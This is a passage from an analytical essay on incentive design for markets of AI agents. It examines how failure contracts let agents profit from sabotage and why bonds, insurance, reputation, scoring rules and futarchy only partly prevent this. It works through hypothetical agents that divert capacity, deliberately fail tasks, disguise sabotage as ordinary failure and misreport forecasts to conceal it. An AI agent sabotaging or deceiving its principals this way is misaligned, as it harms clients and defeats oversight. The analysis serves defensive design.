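Here *m* is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after allowing for the risk of an economy-wide disaster. The proxy score is the agent's reward for the unwanted activity. It rises with each unit of capacity diverted, but by less each time. The agent stops diverting when another unit would lower its expected profit by as much as it would raise the score. An agent that cares only a little about the score diverts nothing.

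Falling wages strengthen this restraint when many agents divert at once, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. Diversion reduces the amount of useful work AI does for firms, so they need fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit if it diverts another unit.

The risk of disaster works in the opposite direction. More diversion makes a disaster more likely and so lowers *m*, but not the agents' scores. Real work then becomes less attractive than the score, so agents divert even more. The same economy can therefore settle into very different states. In Pinter's main numerical example, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect from one another.

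Pinter's agents can't bet against their firms, but it's easy to add a hedge to the model. Suppose the hedge pays the agent a fraction *h* of any profit the firm loses, and the agent values that money as much as it values profit. Leaving aside the cost of the hedge, the agent now maximises

*(1 − h) × m × profit + proxy score*

If *h* is one half, the agent cares half as much about profit, which affects its choices in the same way as doubling the weight it puts on the score. In Pinter's example, nobody diverts if that weight is below about 0.0167, and only the state with heavy diversion remains if it is above about 0.0272. If the weight is 0.015 and every agent hedges half of its stake in profit, the effective weight is 0.030. Diversion then rises from zero to over 90%, even though every agent still gains when its firm does well.

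If *h* is above one, exposure is negative and the restraint disappears. The agent gains from lower profits as well as from a higher score, so it diverts everything. It would ruin production even without a score to earn. Price discipline also reverses, because lower wages make each unit of useful AI work more valuable to the firm, so an agent that has bet against the firm gains more by destroying that work.

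This calculation leaves out penalties and assumes that the bet pays in proportion to lost profit, which an event contract does not do. It also relies on Pinter's assumption that agents value profit, perhaps because a firm's revenue pays for their computing. Kolt would question whether many agents do. Pinter asked several leading AI models for realistic values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. These estimates are guesses, though, and describe agents without hedges.

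Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. Such a controller has an extra reason for caution, because it knows that diverting capacity across all its firms makes a disaster more likely and puts their profits at risk. But if it bet enough against those firms, it would gain from a disaster, as long as the seller of the bet could still pay.

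## Do bonds, insurance and reputation keep an agent's interests aligned?

Most proposals for making markets of AI agents trustworthy would make an agent lose something when its work fails. The agent might forfeit a deposit, lose future customers or bear part of an insured loss. These penalties make sabotage more expensive, but an agent can cancel much of their effect if it can buy cheap contracts that pay out when it fails. Insurance law has a stronger safeguard because it forbids anyone from collecting more than they lost, but derivatives don't have to follow that rule.

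Building contractors have long posted bonds, which they forfeit if their work fails. Many blockchains similarly require validators, who check transactions, to put up coins as a stake. Validators who provably break the rules lose some of their stake, a penalty called slashing (*STAKESURE*, 2024). Several designs for agent economies copy the idea. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents lock up a stake for each task. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing credits and forfeit them if they violate a contract.

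### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users. The standard separates the agent's fee from any money the agent handles for the user.

If the job is to write a report, the user can lose only the fee. A third party therefore holds the fee in escrow, releases it to the agent if an evaluator accepts the work, and otherwise returns it to the user. Escrow isn't enough if the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. The user can then pay a premium to an underwriter, which promises to cover losses and may require the agent to post collateral, called a bond.

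Hua and colleagues give the example of Andy, who wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. They agree on a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. An underwriter charges Andy a 20-cent premium and asks the agent for $1 of collateral. Andy releases the $10, and the agent exchanges it and submits the bank's receipt. If an evaluator accepts the receipt, the agent gets the fee and its collateral back. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit, while the agent may lose its collateral. If the agent refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead at his own risk.

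Hua and colleagues also simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When premiums just matched expected losses, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When premiums were twice as high, losses fell by only 24% because fewer users bought cover. Collateral also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which reduced the number of failures by 12% to 23%.

Every failure in this simulation is a random draw, so no agent fails on purpose. Hua and colleagues leave strategic behaviour to future research. Their formula sets collateral based on the estimated chance of failure and the amount of money at risk. Under one of the settings they tested, an agent with a 5% chance of failure posts about 5% of the amount at risk, and an agent with a 35% chance posts about 95%. This is sensible for accidents, but it gives little protection against sabotage on jobs that look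 safe, because contracts that pay out on failure are cheapest for those jobs and the agent has the least collateral to lose.

In Andy's example, the agent loses its fee and collateral, $3 in total, if the exchange fails. Four contracts that each pay $1 on failure would more than cover that loss.

### How a hedge undoes a bond

Take the base example again, with a $100 fee and failure contracts at 5 cents each, and suppose the client also demands a bond of K dollars. The agent now loses both the fee and the bond if the task fails, so sabotage pays when

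*d(n − B − K) > D*

If sabotage is free, a $500 bond raises the threshold from 100 contracts to 600, which cost $30. If sabotage costs the agent $90 in effort and expected penalties, the threshold rises from 200 contracts to 700, which cost $35. In both cases, a saboteur can offset the $500 bond by spending another $25 on contracts.

The bond costs an honest agent just as much. Honest work fails 5% of the time, so it loses $25 of its bond on average. The agent might reasonably insure itself by buying 500 failure contracts for $25. Its net exposure would then return to $100, the same as without the bond, but the client would still see a $500 deposit.

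A bigger bond has the same problem. To outweigh 10,000 contracts, which cost $500 in total, the client would have to require a bond of $9,900. An honest agent would lose $495 on average, almost five times its fee. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) describes a similar problem on blockchains, where strict slashing can deter honest validators because they may lose their stake without acting maliciously.

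The client could instead take the bond only if it can prove sabotage. That spares honest agents, but it protects the client much less. If the chance of proof is 5%, a $500 bond adds only $25 to the expected penalty, and the threshold rises from 100 contracts to 128.

Bonds do help when failure contracts are expensive or scarce. If contracts cost 50 cents each, a saboteur facing the $500 bond must spend $600 on 1,200 of them. Large orders also push up the price in a thin market. With the automated market maker described earlier, a saboteur with $90 of other costs could not profit until the sponsor risked about $710, compared with about $200 without the bond. A larger position is also easier to notice, although a $30 bet would hardly stand out.

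A bond can also keep an agent careful. With the $500 bond, the agent can hold 520 failure contracts before careful work stops paying, compared with 20 without it. Nobody sells these contracts for most jobs today, so the bond works as intended.

Bonds on blockchains can fail in the same way. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) lists profits from short selling among the possible rewards for disrupting the Ethereum blockchain. It identifies the slashed stake as the main cost, and notes that this stake doesn't grow with the value of the transactions it protects. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain security, calculates a short seller's profit from such an attack by subtracting the number of coins held from the number borrowed, then multiplying the result by the fall in the coin's price. An attacker who holds 1,000 coins and has borrowed 3,000 therefore gains $20,000 if the price falls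 by $10.

Researchers don't always count these outside gains. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) explicitly leaves out short positions when calculating the cost of an attack. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for an agent economy, plans to set penalties based on an agent's work, its rewards and what it could lose through slashing. That list doesn't include bets the agent has made elsewhere.

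### Whose money is at stake?

A bond deters sabotage only if the person or agent who would lose the money also controls the work. A bond posted with the agent's own money affects its choices only if it cares about money, and Kolt doubts that agents do. If the owner posts the bond, the owner has a reason not to withhold computing power from the agent or give it bad instructions, whatever the agent wants. But the owner's incentives then also depend on the owner's other bets, including any in accounts the client can't see.

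Outside investors could also fund most of the bond. Suppose they put up $450 of the $500 and the agent's owner puts up $50. The client still receives $500 if the job fails, but the owner loses only $50 and the fee. If sabotage itself costs nothing, the owner gains from it with just over 150 contracts, which cost about $7.50. The investors have a reason to monitor the agent, but they may know less about it than the client does.

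The blockchain Cardano addresses this problem by paying lower rewards when the operator of a staking pool pledges too little of their own money, according to *Towards an Optimal Staking Design*. In *Your Loss is My Gain*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) describe attacks on staking pools that require only a small stake. They say these attacks expose a gap between a blockchain's technical security and its economic security.

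An owner could also use one deposit to back many jobs. Suppose an agent takes on ten jobs, each with a $100 fee, and a single $500 bond backs all of them. If every job fails, the owner loses $1,500, or $150 per job, so about 150 contracts per job are enough to make failure profitable. If each job had its own $500 bond, it would take 600. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses a similar problem for the people who vote on how prediction markets settle. Its security test compares the possible gains from a false result with the stake the voters would lose, and includes a condition for stakes that back several markets at once.

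The recipient of a forfeited bond also matters. A client who values a job at $100 but would receive a $500 bond if it failed has a reason to reject good work or withhold information the agent needs. An independent evaluator makes false rejections harder. *AgentCity* splits forfeited stakes between a treasury and an insurance pool, which weakens the client's motive if the client can't easily claim the money from the pool.

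Finally, a bond works only if someone can seize it. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) argues that slashing, the confiscation of a misbehaving validator's stake, gives less security than the size of the stake suggests because it depends on the same validators it is meant to punish. With ordinary collateral, courts can enforce the claim.

### Reputation

A good reputation works somewhat like a bond, because an agent that cheats can lose future business. But customers also trust a reputable agent with more money, which gives it more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off for agents that can abandon one identity and start again under another.

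In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals some of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it restarts with hardly any reputation and may have to pay to re-enter the market. Its reputation consists of its average rating and how much of a track record supports that rating. Improving either brings in more business.

When reputation changes very slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if

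*share of the money it can steal × (1 − β) > fee rate*

Here β is the value the agent puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. In the main numerical example, the agent can steal 70% of the money it handles or earn a 6% fee. If β is 0.9, the left side is 7%, so a better reputation makes stealing more tempting. If β is 0.95, the left side is 3.5%, so a better reputation makes stealing less tempting.

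Gatta and colleagues then require the agent to stake a fraction of the money it handles. A thief loses the stake, but an honest agent also gives up what it could have earned by investing that money elsewhere. A larger stake can make theft more tempting if locking up a dollar for one period costs more than 1 − β and the agent handles enough business. For example, if β is 0.95 and locking up a dollar costs 5.5 cents per period, the total cost to an agent that stays honest forever is worth $1.10 today, which is more than the dollar a thief would lose.

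Gatta and colleagues show that when reputation changes extremely slowly, an agent that prefers honest work at one stake still prefers it at a larger one, as long as the stake costs less than the fee brings in. A larger stake can weaken a reputable agent's preference for honesty without reversing it. When they solved the full model numerically, larger stakes generally reduced the range of reputations at which stealing paid. The result might reverse if the stake cost more than the fee brought in, but they leave that case to later work.

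The stake may have to be large. With the main example's numbers and a 5% cost of locking up money, an agent with the best possible reputation would have to stake about 62% of the money it handles before stealing became less profitable than one period of honest work. A smaller stake can be enough if the agent fears losing future business. Larger stakes also make each new customer less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into earning good ratings.

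The agents in this model steal but don't bet on failure. Such a bet would increase the gain from cheating without changing the income from honest work. Suppose sabotage would cost the agent in the base example its $100 fee, its $500 bond and $1,000 of future profit. The agent would then need more than 1,600 failure contracts to outweigh the loss, and 1,600 contracts cost $80.

Sabotage may also damage a reputation much less than theft, because it can look like an ordinary failure. If an agent has succeeded in 190 of 200 jobs and then sabotages the next, its success rate drops from 95% to 94.5%. Few customers would leave over that. An agent with a long record could therefore sabotage a job occasionally with little harm to its reputation, while a single failure would do much more harm to a new agent with three completed jobs.

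### How insurance law stops people profiting from a loss

In the early eighteenth century, people in Britain could insure ships they had no connection with, so they stood to gain if those ships sank. According to I-law, a legal publisher, this made it easier to lose ships and cargo fraudulently and let people gamble on whether ships would arrive. The Marine Insurance Act 1745 made such policies void and illegal from 1746.

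Britain's *Life Assurance Act 1774* applied a similar rule to insurance on people's lives and other events, but not to insurance on ships and goods. According to its preamble, insurance without an interest had introduced "a mischievous kind of gaming". Under the Act, a policy is void if the person it benefits has no interest in the life or event, and someone who does have an interest can't recover more than the value of that interest.

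Lawyers call the first requirement insurable interest. Under the *Marine Insurance Act, 1906*, in the Irish Statute Book, people have this interest if they may benefit from the safe arrival of a ship or cargo or suffer from its loss. Strangers with nothing to lose therefore cannot insure it. The limit on recovery reflects the indemnity principle that insurance should make up for a loss and no more. I-law's *Marine Insurance* traces the marine rules on insurable interest to both this principle and a long history of public policy against gambling.

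Indemnity stops the agent in the base example from gaining by failure, but the agent would have no reason to work carefully if it insured its whole $100 fee. Insurers therefore make policyholders bear part of any loss, called the deductible. Careful work pays for this agent only if it stands to lose more than $80, so the deductible would have to be more than $80 and insurance could cover less than $20 of the fee.

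Indemnity can fail if the insurer values something too highly. An owner whose house would sell for $200,000 but is insured against fire for $300,000 might want it to burn down. Insurers therefore usually refuse to pay for losses that policyholders cause deliberately, and they inspect property and investigate suspicious claims. This exclusion works only if the insurer can prove intent. If an agent misses a deadline because its owner cut its computing budget, there may be very little proof that the owner meant it to fail.

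Derivatives avoid both rules because they pay whether or not the holder has lost anything. For this reason, the barrister Robin Potts advised ISDA in 1997 that credit default swaps weren't insurance. US federal law has since barred states from regulating swaps as insurance. The exemption is useful because a market open only to people with something to lose would have far fewer traders. But it lets an agent get around its insurer's rules. An agent with an $80 deductible can cancel it by buying 80 failure contracts for $4, and with more contracts it would gain from failure.

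### Insurance for AI agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains how insurers could cover AI agents on a large scale. Most of the risk from these agents currently falls under older policies that don't mention AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude it, and a few sell dedicated policies that pay up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate on standards, data and testing.

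Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test agents before covering them, monitor them afterwards, and ask for technical investigations before settling major claims. Those investigations could uncover some sabotage. But their definition of moral hazard, taking more risk once insured, describes a careless policyholder better than one who wants a loss. They discuss contract terms for defining generative AI, excluding certain widespread failures, and treating several losses as one, but none that address outside bets.

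*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting premiums using records of what an agent did, who it worked for and what it could damage. The proposed contracts combine a deductible, a limit and a share of the loss that the user bears. For example, with a $1,000 deductible, a $5,000 limit and a 20% user share, a $10,000 loss would bring a payout of $4,000. The user would still lose $6,000, so they would have no reason to want the loss unless they also held more than 6,000 failure contracts.

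Xu and colleagues also found that accurate premiums alone didn't reduce the worst losses. They used records of 1,000 real programming tasks and estimates of the damage to test a system that could send risky actions for review before the agent carried them out. Reviewing 18.8% of the tasks cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

This would help against an agent that deletes a database to win a bet, but much less against sabotage by doing nothing. The scoring system gives the most weight to actions that can't be reversed, and an action that only reads data gets a risk score near zero. An agent that reads faulty code and approves it, or stops working before a deadline, could therefore look safe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that customer service agents can fail by doing too little, and they would adjust the scores for different kinds of work. Even so, the agent's records wouldn't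 show what its owner had bet.

The Agentic Risk Standard follows the indemnity principle, because the underwriter pays no more than the user's claimed loss. That works if the user and the agent have different owners. Suppose one person secretly controls both the user and the agent in Andy's example. The agent moves the $10 to another of the owner's accounts and reports that the exchange failed. If the policy covers the full $10, the owner keeps the original $10, receives $10 in compensation, and loses the $1 collateral and the 20-cent premium, for a profit of $8.80. To stop this fraud, which is like a staged car accident, the underwriter would have to trace the money or find out who owns both accounts.

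None of these three proposals makes the price or amount of cover depend on what an agent or its owner would gain elsewhere if the work failed. This matters most when the client buys the insurance and someone else does the work. The client with the $50,000 ordering system could insure the whole project and not want it to fail, while one of the five agents holds a bet against it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies its analysis to advanced AI, lists moral hazard among third parties as a factor in how well insurers reduce losses. An insurer could require each agent's owner to declare such bets before work begins. If an owner lied, refusing the claim would punish the client, so the insurer would have to pay the client and then try to recover the money from the owner.

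## Can a market be designed so that nobody gains by causing failure?

Within a single market, a client can pay agents for forecasts in a way that never leaves them better off if the project fails. But the cost grows with the number of agents, and an agent can undo the arrangement by betting a few dollars elsewhere.

### Why let agents bet on failure at all?

Banning bets on failure is the simplest way to stop agents from profiting inside a market when a project fails. But the agents doing the work are often the first to know that a project is in trouble, and such bets give them a reason to reveal it.

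Suppose the agent that tests the $50,000 ordering system finds a fault that cuts the chance of success from 95% to 60%. Contracts that pay $1 on failure still cost 5 cents but are now worth 40 cents. The agent buys some, the price rises, and the client learns about the problem while there is still time to fix it.

If agents can bet only on success, the tester doesn't bet. The price of success stays near 95 cents, and the client can't tell an agent with bad news from one with no news. The tester could report the fault, but if it gets paid only when the system works, it may keep quiet for fear that the client will cancel the project.

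### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on its forecast and what then happens. The rule is "proper" if the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what it really believes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the Brier score as an example. It equals −(f − y)², where f is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A client could turn this into a payment of up to $100:

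*payment = $100 × (1 − (f − y)²)*

Suppose a forecaster believes a project has a 70% chance of success. Reporting 70% earns the forecaster $91 if the project succeeds and $51 if it fails, or $79 on average. Reporting 90% earns $99 if the project succeeds and $19 if it fails, or $75 on average.

This works only if the forecaster can't change the outcome. If f is the forecast probability of success, success pays the forecaster $100 × (2f − 1) more than failure, so a forecaster who has said less than 50% earns more if the project fails. At a forecast of 30%, it gets $91 for failure and $51 for success, a difference of $40. It could also plan the sabotage in advance, forecasting certain failure and then ruining the project to collect $100.

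### Paying for success as well

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) looks for ways to pay forecasters without rewarding sabotage. One of its examples is a company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed, which might reward employees for sabotaging the launch. The paper calls a payment rule "principal-aligned" if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of the principal, which in this example is the company. When a project can only succeed or fail, such a rule must pay a forecaster at least as much if the project succeeds as if it fails, whatever the forecaster predicted.

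The client can meet this condition by adding a flat $100 bonus for success. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still pays the most.

| Forecast chance of success | No bonus: success / failure | $100 bonus: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 / $100 | $100 / $100 |
| 30% | $51 / $91 | $151 / $91 |
| 70% | $91 / $51 | $191 / $51 |
| 100% | $100 / $0 | $200 / $0 |

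A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 30% now expects $109 from saying so and $93 from claiming 70%. It earns more by reporting bad news than by hiding it, but never by making the project fail. If an agent already gets a $100 fee for success, the fee can replace the bonus. Ottaviani and Sørensen's traders have no such stake in success, so those who bet against their project also work against it.

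The difficulty with principal-aligned mechanisms is their cost when many agents take part. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the ratio of this cost to that of an ordinary mechanism grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) describes the result as paying up to n times as much for n forecasters.

The comparison is fair only if both mechanisms give agents a similar incentive to forecast well. In a correction to their paper, Shi and colleagues measure this incentive as the amount an agent could lose if it ignored the evidence and always gave the same answer. Under the $100 rule, an agent that always says 50% loses $25 on average when the true chance is 0% or 100%.

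An ordinary market can give every agent this incentive. Agents take turns revising a shared forecast, and each one collects the payment for its own forecast and pays the agent before it what that agent is due. The payments between agents cancel out, so the client pays only for the final forecast. But any agent that lowers the shared forecast gains from failure. An agent that moves it from 95% to 60%, for example, is $70 better off if the project fails than if it succeeds.

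To rule this out for every possible revision, the client would have to promise each agent a $200 success bonus, because any of them might be the one with bad news. For the five agents building the ordering system, the bonuses would total $1,000, ten times their combined fees. For 50 agents they would total $10,000, while the ordinary market costs at most $100. The client could pay less if sabotage carried a penalty, or if some of the agents had no power to damage the project. Shi and colleagues also examined limits on what agents can do and found similar overpayment.

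Deadlines need a slightly different rule, because a worker can slow down to make its own prediction come true. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, show that, whatever the worker predicted, finishing later must never pay more. For a task that takes at most ten days, one payment in dollars that fits their conditions is

*100 − (predicted days − actual days)² + (10 − actual days)²*

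Suppose a worker predicted six days but could finish in four. Without the last term in the payment rule, the worker would get $96 for finishing early and $100 for delaying until day six. With it, finishing early pays $132 and delaying pays $116. If the same rule also pays the manager who submits the prediction, the two of them can't gain by colluding.

### When the forecast decides what happens

A client usually wants forecasts to act on. But *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that the principal in Shi and colleagues' setting only watches what happens and pays.

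A success bonus removes the motive for sabotage, but it can create a motive to hide bad news when the client acts on the forecast. Suppose the client cancels any project with a forecast chance of success below 50% and pays forecasters nothing for cancelled projects. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would get nothing by saying so, but can keep the project going by saying 50% and then expect $105 under the bonus rule.

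*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows that a principal can offset an expert's interest in a decision if it knows exactly what that interest is. Here the client could pay $125 for every cancelled project. The forecaster expects the same $125 from an honest forecast when the chance is exactly 50%, so it prefers cancellation below that point and continuation above it. But agents could then make money by taking on hopeless projects.

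A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one group of patients, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast can be right. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which is off by only 20 points but leaves the patients without extra care.

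The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming extra care is given and one assuming it isn't. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts like these have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. But they prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to get that answer from the forecaster.

Othman and Sandholm found the main reason in 2010. In one of their examples, which Hudson recounts, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. The client picks the option with the better forecast and can check only that forecast. Under the $100 quadratic rule without a bonus, an honest forecaster expects $75. If the forecaster falsely gives the better option a 20% chance, the client picks the worse one and never discovers the lie. The forecaster then expects $81.25, because the worse option's result is easier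 to predict.

The forecaster can do this without having an outside bet or disliking the client. The same thing can happen in markets. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives the example of a manager choosing between two job candidates. The market on the candidate who doesn't get the job is void, so an expert can place misleading trades in it without losing money.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the client always picks the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule rewards accuracy the same way whichever outcome the client prefers.

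The client can get around the problem by giving every option some chance of being picked and paying more for forecasts about unlikely picks. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to choosing a really bad option, even occasionally.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies another approach, which is to pay for good results. With the $100 success bonus, an honest forecaster expects $125 if the client picks the better option and about $106 if it picks the worse one, so the forecaster has no reason to mislead the client. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the client adds a suitably scaled accuracy score to a payment based on how much it values the result. That payment is easy to set when an ordering system either works or doesn't, but much harder when the client has to put a price on every possible outcome, as a hospital would.

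### Making forecasters compete

In Hudson's solution, the client asks at least two predictors to forecast the result of each option, and doesn't have to put a price on any outcome. Each predictor gets its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. In the main version, the client judges each option by its most favourable forecast.

Suppose two predictors know the chances of the earlier options, 50% and 25%. If both are honest, the client picks the better option and each predictor expects $0. If one of them gives the better option only a 20% chance, the client still picks it because of the other's forecast, and the liar loses $9 on average. If both tell this lie, the client picks the worse option and each predictor still expects $0. Either could then gain $9 on average by telling the truth about the better option, so an agreement to lie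 would not be stable.

A predictor can't gain by lying, because an easier prediction raises both predictors' scores equally and the increases cancel out. Hudson proves that the client picks its preferred option in any equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scoring rules can give this incentive for honesty. In a simple simulated environment, training models to compete this way made their predictions more accurate and the client's choices better. It could also remove manipulative behaviour that the models had already learned. Since predictors expect to earn nothing from competing, a client would have to pay them to take part.

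The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one of two predictors knows nothing and says 50% for everything. The client averages their forecasts, a method that Hudson shows is safe when both predictors are fully informed. The informed predictor can say 20% for the better option and 25% for the worse one. The averages are then 35% and 37.5%, so the client picks the worse option. The informed predictor expects to beat its rival by $6.25 on the worse option, but could only have tied on the better one.

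The predictors also need different owners. If one owner controls both, their combined payment is zero whatever they report, so the owner loses no money by lying. Even a small outside reward would then make lying worthwhile.

Competition strengthens the incentive to sabotage if a predictor can also do the work badly. Suppose its rival gives a project a 95% chance of success. The predictor says 5% and then makes the project fail. It scores $99.75 and its rival scores $9.75, so it makes a profit of $90, the difference between the two. Its exposure is minus $180, twice as large as under the ordinary quadratic rule. Hudson's proof assumes that predictors can influence the outcome only through the client's choice, so it does not cover this case.

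A client could add a $200 success bonus for each predictor, but that brings back the cost Shi and colleagues identified. It could instead use only predictors with no access to the work, which seems safer. But those predictors might not know about the fault the tester found, and the client wanted a market partly to hear about such faults.

### Futarchy and its gatekeepers

Futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal for government by conditional markets, would use prices to make decisions. An organisation such as a DAO could set up two markets in its own token. Trades in the PASS market count only if a proposal passes, and trades in the FAIL market count only if it doesn't. The proposal passes if the PASS price is high enough compared with the FAIL price.

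Much of the debate about futarchy concerns whether these prices show what a decision would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses the example of traders betting on Tesla's share price if Elon Musk is fired and if he stays. The price in the "fired" market shows what the shares would be worth in situations where the company fires Musk, which it might do only after some other disaster. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices can be badly misleading, but says the cause is information that arrives after the price forms and before the decision.

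The 2026 forum post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* raises the separate problem that people can make money by exploiting the decision rule itself. It describes five attacks, and the one closest to sabotage doesn't require a bet.

A company that provides trading liquidity to a DAO asks for a $500,000 renewal grant, but its services are worth only $100,000. The PASS and FAIL tokens would normally trade at about $1, and the proposal passes if PASS trades at least 2% above FAIL. Traders think PASS is worth $0.99 because the grant is a bad deal, so the proposal should fail. The company then threatens to withdraw its services if it doesn't get the grant. If traders believe the threat, FAIL drops to $0.965. PASS then needs to trade at only about $0.984, so at $0.99 the proposal passes, and the company collects $400,000 more than its services are worth.

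The prices in this example are correct, because paying is better for the DAO than suffering the sabotage. The DAO would do better still with a known policy of refusing all threats, since the company would then have no reason to make one. But a DAO that decides by comparing two prices can't commit to such a policy. The company also never has to carry out a successful threat, so it can use the same one again.

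One commenter replied that this problem is probably more theoretical than practical, because if a DAO gives in once, traders will expect more extortion and mark the token down by much more than the cost of one grant. The commenter cited a developer who had asked an organisation to hire him at an inflated rate while it was cutting costs. Hiring him might have cost 1% or 2% of the organisation's value, but the commenter would have valued its token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal had passed.

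In the grant example, a further 5% discount would lower PASS to about $0.94, and the proposal would fail. The post's author agreed that this weakens the attack but argued that a big enough threat would still work. If the company could do enough damage to lower FAIL to $0.90, PASS would need to be only about $0.92 for the proposal to pass. I think the discount makes small threats unprofitable but doesn't help much against someone who runs a service the DAO can't do without.

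Another attack shows why a ban on negative bets would be dangerous here too. A proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that nobody needs. Traders think PASS is worth $0.98, so the proposer buys enough of it to hold the price at $1.02 and loses 4 cents on each token. If others sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 to gain $1 million. When only people who already own tokens can sell, there may be too few sellers to stop this, because many owners would rather keep their tokens even if they dislike the proposal. Short selling would let outsiders oppose it.

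The post recommends that reviewers reject threats, vague proposals and contracts that let the proposer avoid doing the work. But the reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block everyone else's, so the organisation would have to trust them. The author knows of no other defence that deals with all five attacks.

Brown and McCormick (2026) had a similar problem in *Carroll Mechanisms* when they tried to build a market that would help groups make decisions by rewarding traders for revealing their reasoning. They couldn't find a way to add the features they wanted without also exposing the market to damaging attacks.

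### Bets in another market

All of these designs control payments inside one market, but an agent can bet in another. Suppose a client pays an agent for its forecast under the $100 rule, with the $100 success bonus. As in the base example, the project has a 95% chance of success if the agent works honestly and a 5% chance if the agent sabotages it. If the agent works and forecasts honestly, it earns about $190 on average. If it sabotages the project and truthfully forecasts a 5% chance of success, it earns about $100 on average.

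The agent loses $90 by choosing sabotage, as in the base example, so buying just over 100 failure contracts elsewhere, for about $5, again makes sabotage profitable.

The 5% forecast would at least warn the client. The agent could avoid this by forecasting 95% and sabotaging the project anyway. It would then earn only about $19 from the client and need 190 outside contracts to make up the difference. Hiding the plan therefore requires another 90 contracts, which cost $4.50 in total.

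If the client knew about the agent's outside bet, it could offset the bet by paying more for success. An agent with 1,000 failure contracts would need an extra $1,000. Boutilier shows that a principal who knows an expert's outside interest only roughly can't guarantee honesty, but can limit how far the expert will misreport and how much the principal loses as a result. When an agent can bet from an anonymous wallet, the client may not know even roughly what the agent has at stake.

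*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) finds that if everyone knows for certain that a trader has an outside stake in the decision, the market can in many cases still reveal all the traders' information. Other traders can allow for a bias they know about. But if they only suspect a hidden stake, they can't tell whether a falling forecast reflects a real fault or an attempt to influence the client.

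The manipulators of Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts also worked across two markets. Dai and colleagues find that the manipulation made Bitcoin's own price less informative, which harmed the Bitcoin market, whose operators had no say over Polymarket's rules. Polymarket could make the manipulation unprofitable by lengthening its settlement window, but a client can't use averaging to protect against a missed deadline.

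A client's own market with success bonuses could work reasonably well while outside contracts on ordinary jobs remain scarce. A rival firm could still pay an agent to fail, even without an outside market. Bacon and colleagues' rule stops the worker and the manager from gaining by colluding, but it doesn't cover a bribe from outside the company.

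## Would disclosure rules and trading bans work on AI agents?

A trading ban should be easier to enforce on an AI agent than on a person, because whoever runs the agent decides which tools it can use. It would be harder to enforce on the agent's owner, who can bet from an account the client has never heard of. Disclosure rules written for large investors would also miss a $10 bet. Measures that limit how much damage one agent can do are probably the most dependable, since they work even when nobody knows who has bet on what.

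### Reporting votes and exposure together

Hu and Black proposed that large investors report their votes together with their economic exposure, including exposure through derivatives. Under such a rule, Perry would have had to disclose 9.89% of Mylan's votes and an economic stake of roughly zero.

Britain tightened its disclosure rules for takeover bids in 2005. Hu and Black concluded from the British experience that decoupling around bids was reasonably common, that disclosure gave useful information about it, and that filing the reports wasn't much of a burden. In October 2007, 14 of London's biggest hedge funds asked European regulators to require disclosure of ownership through derivatives.

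Britain went further in 2009, when contracts that track a share price began to count towards the 3% stake at which an investor must report. That reveals investors who have exposure but no votes. Rules on short selling come closer to revealing those who have votes without exposure. From 2012, Britain published the names of investors whose net short position, including derivatives, reached 0.5% of a company's shares. A 2025 law replaces the names with a total for each company, so the company won't be able to tell from it whether any of those investors also has votes.

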